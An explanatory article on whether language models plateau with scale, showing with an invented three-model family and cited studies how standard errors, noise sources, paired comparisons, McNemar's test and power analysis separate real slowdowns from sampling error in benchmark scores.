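# Do language models plateau with scale? Telling a real plateau from sampling error when model sizes are compared on a benchmark

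## What does it mean to say that scores stop rising with model size?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. One of the most dependable ways to make these models more capable has been to make them larger and train them on more text. With each new generation, people ask whether this still works. Those who think it has stopped working say that performance has reached a plateau, and they usually point to test scores in which the largest model beats the next largest by only a point or two.

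A gap of a point or two between models of different sizes is hard to interpret. It may be a small but real gain, chance, or a sign that the test has become too easy to show a larger gain. Telling these apart requires some terms from machine learning and statistics.

### Benchmarks, model size and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), by the AI developer Anthropic, lists three questions from MMLU, a well-known benchmark: who discovered the first virus, what the inverse of a given function is, and who called jurisprudence the eye of law. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

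A protocol is everything that fixes how researchers run a benchmark: the prompt, any worked examples in it, the tools the model may use, its token budget (a token is a word or a piece of one), the number of attempts at each question and the method of scoring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the term in much the same way. It warns that testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one. A score therefore depends on the protocol as well as the model and the benchmark.

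Model size means the number of parameters, the internal numerical values that training adjusts. Even this count can be ambiguous. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the model of that name, gives 35 billion active parameters and 1 trillion in total, because the model is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a fraction of the parameters on any one token. A chart of score against size could plot the model at either number, and the two are almost thirty times apart. Many people also use "size" to mean training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

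Pretraining is the long early stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy, measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Raschka points out that the loss measures prediction, not success at tasks.

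A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and use to predict the loss of a larger one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes the best-known version, in which loss falls as a power of model size and training data towards the irreducible loss, a floor that would remain however large both became. Each tenfold increase removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining distance to the floor. If one increase removes a fifth of that distance, the next removes a fifth of a smaller distance, so the improvements shrink even when the scaling law holds perfectly.

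### An invented model family

Suppose a developer trains three models of different sizes with the same recipe and tests each model once on the same 500 questions.

| Parameters | Correct answers out of 500 | Score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 380 | 76.0% | |
| 100 billion | 400 | 80.0% | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 billion | 408 | 81.6% | 1.6 points |

The first tenfold increase in size brought 20 more right answers out of 500, and the next brought 8. If the middle model had got four fewer questions right and the largest model four more, both gains would have been 3.2 points, and progress would have looked steady. Whether the smaller second gain is evidence of a plateau therefore depends on how easily chance can shift a score by four questions.

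### What the statistics are for

The 500 questions are a sample of all the questions that someone might have written for the benchmark. Researchers at Anthropic suggest imagining that larger "question universe" and treating a model's average score over all of it as the quantity of interest. The model's expected score is this average, taken over unlimited questions and attempts. A model whose expected score is 80% will seldom get exactly 400 of the 500 questions right.

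In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards institute NIST makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a claim about the wider population also has to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. People who talk about a plateau nearly always mean a plateau in generalized accuracy.

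The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the expected score, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of these intervals would contain the expected score.

A significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap between two models' scores at least as large as the measured one if their expected scores were equal. When that probability falls below a threshold, usually 5%, researchers call the difference statistically significant. Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size. Researchers mainly use it to check, before running an evaluation, whether 500 questions are enough to detect a gain of, say, 1.6 points. With too few questions, the test will probably miss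 small differences.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that the invented family has plateaued could mean that the data do not distinguish the scores of the two larger models, that the expected score on this benchmark under this protocol has stopped rising, or that the models have stopped improving. People switch between these claims in conversation, but each needs its own evidence.

If the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is large, the scores will probably be statistically tied whether the larger model is no better, one point better or two points better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark "stagnated" when its top models score statistically alike but are not near its ceiling. They list possible causes: limits of the models, noise in the evaluation, a benchmark too insensitive to detect the differences,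 and flaws in the benchmark itself. Only the first of these would mean that the models' ability had plateaued.

Ties of this kind are common. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the scores of the five best models were close together relative to the uncertainty. Those five models could come from any developer and be of any size, so the count shows how often top scores are crowded together, not how often extra size stops raising scores. The researchers also deliberately enlarged the uncertainty to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Their formula treats a benchmark of 500 questions as if it had about 22. With ordinary standard errors, fewer of the top scores would count as tied.

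A workable definition of a plateau is a stated range of model sizes over which the expected score, under a stated protocol, rises by less than the smallest gain that matters. The researcher fixes this margin before seeing the data. Because the expected score can't be observed directly, the data have to rule out a gain as large as the margin, and a tie between two measured scores does not do this by itself. A researcher who cares only about gains of five points could perhaps establish a plateau between 100 and 1,000 billion parameters with a modest number of questions, but one who cares about half a point would need far more.

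The definition should include the protocol because a different protocol can give a different trend. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, looked for a speed-up in several metrics. Some showed one, but a metric that Epoch AI built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark did not. The report suggests a possible reason, which is that WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent training has not concentrated on those conditions.

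A flat score on one benchmark is not enough to show that models have stopped improving. Researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this directly in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They took questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly and kept only newer models' correct answers, so the scores could not show which newer model was better. A language model then compared the full transcripts of those answers in pairs, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. Their prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the scores alone. Models with identical scores still differed in ability, and their transcripts showed signs of the difference. The method is not reliable across every change in the models. Judge models from late 2024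 underrated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through long intermediate steps before answering.

Models can also improve without getting larger. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits curves to leaderboard results to estimate the score that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach before and after a cutoff date. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the estimate rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. A person who says "the models have stopped improving" may mean that size no longer helps or that nothing does. Because scores can rise this much at a fixed size, models could keep improving even if size stopped helping.

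Ability can also improve while loss barely changes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period to post-training (the stages of training after pretraining) and the move to reasoning models. However, OpenAI measured the losses on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

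### Why forecasters need to know

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a curve. For example, the Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2023 and Liu explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, extrapolates scaling laws to bound the compute that transformative AI would require. It then combines this bound with simple models of investment, algorithms and costs to get a date. It links loss to ability through a Turing test. Under its assumptions, halving the gap between the loss and its floor doubles the time a judge needs to tell the model from a human. If the loss stopped falling well above the floor, models would never reach the ability that the forecast requires.

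Other forecasters measure progress in effective compute, which expresses better algorithms as the increase in scale that would have brought the same improvement. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of about six tenfold increases from a first year of algorithmic research by AI systems. The forecast then depends on how much one tenfold increase improves a model, and an error in that estimate is repeated for each of the six.

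Mistaking a period of slow progress for a plateau makes forecasts too low. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses that Pachocki published. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who extended the first line at the end of 2025 would have expected about a seventh of the rate that followed. The lines plot loss against release date, so the example is more about extrapolation than about model size. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute, which would come closer to showing whether scaling still helps.

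A forecaster who misses a plateau will predict scores that are too high. In the invented family, someone who had seen only the two smaller models and expected another 4.0-point gain would have predicted 84.0% for the largest, 2.4 points above its actual score. The three scores alone don't show how much of that shortfall is a real slowdown and how much is sampling error from testing on 500 questions.

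## How much can a benchmark score move by chance?

The middle model of the invented family answered 400 of 500 questions correctly. It would probably have scored a little higher or lower on a different 500 questions from the same pool, or on a second attempt at the same ones. Retraining it from scratch would also have changed the score. These sources of noise differ in size, and reducing one often doesn't reduce the others.

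### The standard error of a score

On a question with a right or wrong answer, the score is 1 or 0. If the model is right with probability p, the variance of that score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows p, so researchers substitute the measured score. For the middle model this gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, about nine questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If a model's expected score were 80%, its number of correct answers would differ from 400 by at least four in about 70% of tests. The largest model's lead of eight questions is smaller than the standard error of either score, though a proper comparison needs the standard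 error of the difference.

| Questions | Standard error at a score of 50% | at 80% | at 95% | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points | 2.2 points | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 78.2% to 81.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 79.2% to 80.8% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. If a benchmark gives partial credit, the standard error formula uses the variance of the measured scores instead of p(1 − p), which applies to right-or-wrong answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that Meta's Llama 3 developers also used p(1 − p) for partial-credit scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

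### Data noise and prediction noise

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Write pᵢ for the probability that it gets question i right. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of a one-attempt score into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

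Some draws of 500 questions are easier for the model than others. This data noise grows with the variance of pᵢ across questions. The model may also answer the same question differently on different attempts, and this prediction noise grows with the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose two models both have an expected score of 80%. The consistent model always answers the same 80% of the universe of possible questions correctly and always fails the rest, while the erratic model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If each takes the 500-question test once, both scores have a standard error of 1.8 points. If they retake the same test, the consistent model gets exactly the same score, but the erratic model's number of correct answers varies around 400 with a standard deviation of about nine. Averaging ten attempts at each question would cut the erratic model's standard error to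 0.6 points but leave the consistent model's at 1.8.

Real models fall between these extremes. Averaging K attempts per question divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance alone. Miller works through a case in which question difficulty is uniform, meaning that pᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6, so the variance with K attempts is (1 + 2/K)/3 of the variance with one. On 500 questions the standard error would fall as follows:

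| Attempts per question | Variance compared with one attempt | Standard error on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 44% | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 33% | 1.3 |

In this example, repeated attempts at each question can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Tripling the number of questions to 1,500, with one attempt at each, would reduce the variance as much as unlimited attempts at 500. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests reaching the same limit with less computation by scoring the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of sampling an answer.

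In practice, difficulty is not spread evenly, and a model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Wang (Meta, 2025, revised 2026) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, describes real models well. Under this curve, data noise and prediction noise each make up half the variance of a single model's score. If the curve held for the invented family, unlimited attempts at each question would lower the middle model's standard error only from 1.8 points to about 1.3.

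Wang mainly measures the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. Models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the data noise cancels in that difference, but the prediction noise does not. With about 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from prediction noise was around twice that from data noise. It was about six times as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Extra attempts therefore help more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's score.

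Wang also found that the total noise in these paired differences has a variance close to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy and each question is answered once. Readers can therefore estimate the noise from a published score alone. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing, and Wang checked it only on benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong.

Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature zero the model always picks its most probable token, so in principle it repeats itself exactly. Take true-or-false questions with pᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gets the questions with pᵢ above 0.5 right and the others wrong. The data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single attempt before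 the change, and averaging repeated attempts can no longer reduce any of it. The expected score can shift too. If pᵢ is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the score rises from 67% to 75%. Wang saw a similar shift from prediction noise to data noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

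Agreement between reruns is weak evidence of precision. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, researchers ran one model three times at temperature zero and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks they checked. They warn against using that figure to decide whether two models differ, because the reruns used the same questions and so left out variation from the choice of questions, which they consider the dominant source of uncertainty. Reruns can also disagree widely when a benchmark is small. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs for each of nine models. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions worth 3.3 points each.

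To estimate both kinds of noise, an evaluator has to run the model several times on each question. The variance among attempts at the same question, averaged over questions, estimates the prediction variance. The variance of the per-question averages overstates the data variance, because with few attempts some prediction noise remains in each average, and the evaluator has to subtract that noise. With five attempts per question on MATH500, Wang's uncorrected estimates of the paired data variance were typically off by about 70%, even when the calculation used 2,000 questions.

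### Questions that come in groups

If the middle model attempts each of the 500 questions ten times and we put n = 5,000 into the formula, the standard error comes out at 0.6 points. Under Wang's curve the true figure is about 1.3, because ten answers to the same question are not independent. Answers to different questions can also be dependent. A reading-comprehension benchmark often asks several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Multilingual benchmarks may contain the same problem in many languages.

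Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, allow for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the method multiplies together the distances of their scores from the overall average. The product is positive when the model does well on both questions or badly on both. Adding up these products, dividing by n² and adding the result to the ordinary squared standard error gives the clustered version:

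clustered standard error² = standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the extra term is about zero. If the model always gets all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, each group counts as one question. If the middle model's questions came from 100 passages with five questions each, its standard error could rise from 1.8 points to as much as 4.0.

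Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below squares the ratio of the two errors to estimate how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
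| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures a score much less precisely. Treating its 9,622 questions as independent makes a two-point change look like more than four standard errors, when it is about one and a half. The number of questions is a poor guide to precision unless one also knows how the questions were sampled.

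### Small benchmarks

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. The approximation is good for thousands of questions. Benchmarks of expert-level work are often far smaller because their questions are expensive to write. MLE-bench, for instance, contains 75 machine-learning competitions.

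If a model answers all 20 questions of a small test correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is also zero. The 95% interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model's accuracy is known exactly. With 19 correct answers, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, even though a score can't exceed 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on tens of thousands of simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They set each model's true accuracy themselves and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the benchmark's questions, also missed too often.

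They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval in effect pulls the estimate towards 50% and widens the range when there are few questions. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, and after S correct answers out of N it uses a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 83.9% to 100% and the Bayesian one is 83.9% to 99.9%. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 76.4% to 99.1%. On small benchmarks with grouped questions, the clustered standard error fails too, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage in their simulations.

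The correction hardly matters for the invented family. With 400 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, and the ordinary formula gives 76.5% to 83.5%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many questions make the ordinary formula safe, because it depends on the case. They argue that the better intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse on large benchmarks, so there is little reason not to use them.

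### Differences between training runs

The noise described so far concerns one finished model. Training adds its own randomness because it starts from random parameter values and takes the training text in a random order. Two runs with the same recipe and number of parameters produce different models, and no amount of testing one of them shows how much the other would differ. Whether size helps is a question about the recipe at each size rather than any one model it produces.

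Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. The table compares the standard deviation of the final scores across the ten runs with the formula's standard error for the average score.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from the formula |
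|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points | 0.46 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |

The runs differed by less than the standard error on each of these benchmarks, though only just on GSM8K. Part of the spread on the small benchmarks is probably luck on individual questions, not a difference in ability. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained ten models at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Such disagreements largely average out over 10,000 questions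 but not over 100.

Other repeated-training studies give spreads of a similar size. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), three runs each at 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters gave standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.56 points on a suite of benchmarks, although three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread in loss across five runs per condition for models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did, so either source of randomness alone produced most of the variation.

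Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, can be much noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points on its 1,000-question benchmark. Scores from repeated fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed varied roughly twice as much.

Repeating a training run is expensive, so researchers usually do it only for small models. *ReScraper* (2026), for example, has five runs at 400 million parameters, its smallest size, with a standard deviation of about 2.5% of the average score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper substitute. They trained twenty models with about a billion parameters, varying the starting values in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks on which these runs differed most were also the ones on which a single model's score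 varied most between checkpoints, the copies saved during training. A developer can therefore roughly estimate run-to-run noise by testing the last few checkpoints of one run. One such model's accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 points in its last 30 checkpoints.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, this method gave a standard deviation of 0.3% of the score on HellaSwag and 2.4% on GSM8K, or about 0.2 and 1.9 points at a score of 80%. Adding questions did not reliably reduce checkpoint noise. AutoBencher, a set of about 33,000 machine-written questions, had more of it than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy.

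The variances of independent sources of noise add. If the expected scores of different training runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the middle model's total standard deviation on 500 questions would rise only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. On 10,000 questions it would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and adding more questions could never bring it below 0.5. It is therefore reasonable to worry mainly about noise from the choice of questions on a small benchmark, but variation between training runs may matter more on a very large one.

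A standard deviation also understates the risk of an occasional bad run. Van der Wal and colleagues studied fifty models and found two clear outliers, both among the ten models at the largest size. The accuracy of both dropped suddenly during training. A developer who had trained one model per size and got one of those two could easily have mistaken a failed run for a slowdown in scaling, although spikes in the training loss were a warning sign in both runs.

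## How should two sizes of model be compared on the same questions?

The three models in the invented family answered the same 500 questions. Comparing their results question by question is much more precise than comparing only their overall scores. The table sorts the questions by which models answered them correctly.

| Small | Medium | Large | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 332 |
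| right | right | wrong | 18 |
| right | wrong | right | 18 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 12 |
| wrong | right | right | 38 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 12 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 20 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 50 |

To compare the medium model with the large one, we can leave out the small model and merge the rows that differ only in its answer.

| | Large right | Large wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medium right | 370 | 30 |
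| Medium wrong | 38 | 62 |

The two models had the same result on 432 questions. The large model's lead of eight comes from the other 68, of which only the large model got 38 right and only the small model got 30 right.

### Comparing averages and comparing questions

The simplest way to test the 1.6-point gain is to combine the standard errors of the two scores:

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.79² + 1.73²) = 2.5 points

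This formula suits two models that answered separate random samples of questions. Readers also have to use it when two developers publish only scores and standard errors. When both models answer the same questions, the formula overstates the noise in the gap between their scores, because it is derived for scores that vary independently. An easy draw of shared questions usually raises both scores and leaves the gap about the same.

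A paired comparison gives each question a difference, dᵢ, which is the large model's score on it minus the medium model's. Here dᵢ is +1 on 38 questions, −1 on 30 and 0 on 432. The average of these differences is 8/500, or 1.6 points, the same gain as before. Only the standard error changes:

variance of d = (38 + 30)/500 − (8/500)² = 0.136

paired standard error = √(0.136/500) = 1.65 points

The paired method gives a 95% interval for the gain of −1.6 to +4.8 points, compared with −3.3 to +6.5 for the unpaired method. Both intervals include zero, but the paired one is about a third narrower and required no extra testing.

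The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance, which is positive when the two models tend to get the same questions right. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance only because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so it does not reduce prediction noise.

In the invented family, the medium and large models' results have a correlation of 0.56, and pairing them helps as much as having 2.3 times as many questions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar benefit in real data. In 40 comparisons among five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.

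Many readers instead check whether the two models' error bars overlap. This is the least sensitive method, because the gap must exceed the sum of the two margins of error, which is always larger than the margin of error of the difference. The table gives the smallest gain that would be significant under each method in the invented family.

| Method | Small to medium (measured gain 4.0) | Medium to large (measured gain 1.6) |
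|---|---|---|
| Error bars must not overlap | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Unpaired test | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Paired test | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Pairing the results by question shows a gain from the small model to the medium one that an unpaired comparison doesn't establish. The medium model correctly answered 50 questions that the small one missed, and missed 30 that the small one got right, so the variance of the differences is 80/500 − (20/500)² = 0.158 and the paired standard error is 1.78 points. The paired confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points and excludes zero, while the unpaired interval runs from −1.1 to +9.1 and includes it. The two models' error bars also overlap between 76.5% and 79.7%, so checking only for overlap would miss the gain.

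### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong answers, the standard paired test is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It uses only the questions on which the two models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test therefore asks how often 68 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 38 to 30. With b wins for one model and c for the other, it computes

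χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the step from medium to large, χ² is 8²/68 = 0.94, and the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good) is 0.33. For the step from small to medium, χ² is 20²/80 = 5.0 and the p-value is 0.025.

An exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities instead of approximating them. It gives 0.40 and 0.033, so neither conclusion changes. The two versions can disagree near the threshold. In an example from Kotawala, two models differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, and the approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049 while the exact test gives 0.054. A claim is weak if it depends on which version the researcher chose.

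The exact test also sets a minimum number of wins. Five wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.063, and six wins and no losses give 0.031, so on any benchmark a larger model has to win at least six questions before the result can be significant. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents with 60 tasks per benchmark, calculates that no measured gain smaller than six tasks, or ten points, could reach significance. It also calculates that a change that truly fixed 5% of the tasks and broke none would have produced a significant result only 7.9% of the time, and that detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

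McNemar's test requires the results on each question, which published reports often omit. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. When none of these is available, a reader can use Wang's approximation, which takes the standard error of one model's score as the standard error of the difference. For the medium and large models, this gives about 1.8 points, a little above the true 1.65.

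As with single scores, comparisons must account for grouped questions, but here what matters is how the differences between the two models' scores cluster by group. Kotawala compared the models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and found a gap of 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 of them would have been enough to detect a gap that large with 80% power. But the gap was concentrated in a few subjects, and correcting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, so a researcher who cares only about those 14 would not need it.

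### How small a gain can a benchmark detect?

A paired result is significant when the measured gain is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured gains scatter around the true gain, so a true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would produce a significant result only about half the time. To produce one 80% of the time, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable difference with 80% power is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For the medium and large models, where the standard error is 1.65 points, this is 2.80 × 1.65 = 4.6 points.

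Solving for the number of questions gives the sample-size formula, in which δ is the gain to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / δ²

The next table applies it to two models that disagree on 13.6% of questions, as the medium and large models do.

| True gain | Power with 500 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | 10,700 |
| 1.6 points | 16% | 4,160 |
| 2 points | 23% | 2,660 |
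| 3 points | 45% | 1,180 |
| 4 points | 68% | 660 |
| 4.6 points | 80% | 500 |

If the large model really were 1.6 points better than the medium one, a test with 500 questions would miss the gain about five times out of six. The measured 1.6 points is itself noisy, so the table should not be read as an estimate of the power of the test the developer actually ran. Kotawala warns against putting a measured gain into a power calculation as if it were the true one, as do Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. It is more useful to start the calculation from the smallest gain that matters.

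The number of questions needed to detect a gain depends on how often the two models disagree. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* calculates how many it takes to detect a two-point gain from 80% to 82%. An unpaired test needs 6,039. A paired test needs 4,904 if the models have the same result on 75% of questions, 2,941 if they do on 85%, and 1,372 if they do on 93%. Small gains are therefore easier to detect between models that usually get the same results, such as neighbouring sizes trained with the same recipe.

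Low power also distorts the gains that do reach significance. On the 500-question test, a measured gain from medium to large has to exceed 3.2 points to be significant. If the true gain were 1.6 points, every significant gain would be at least twice the true one. If the true gain were one point, about one significant result in twenty would favour the smaller model. Card and colleagues found that low power was common in research on language processing. They estimated that MRPC, a 1,725-question test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, could detect gains of 1.62 points over the best model of the time, but the average improvement that papers claimed on it was 0.63 points. They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power.

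Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The figure comes from a worked example of detecting a three-point gain, in which two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, which leads to 969 questions, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which leads to 727. The advice is still reasonable because the example leaves out prediction noise. The invented family, which has some, would need 1,180 questions to detect the same gain.

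### Adding attempts to a paired comparison

Miller's full formula separates the variance of the differences into parts that respond to different remedies:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly. σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are how many times each model attempts each question. Pairing makes ω² small, and repeated attempts shrink the other two terms. Doing only one of these leaves much of the noise in place.

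Wang illustrates the combined effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many attempts averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

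Averaging also changed the conclusion of Wang's comparison of two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

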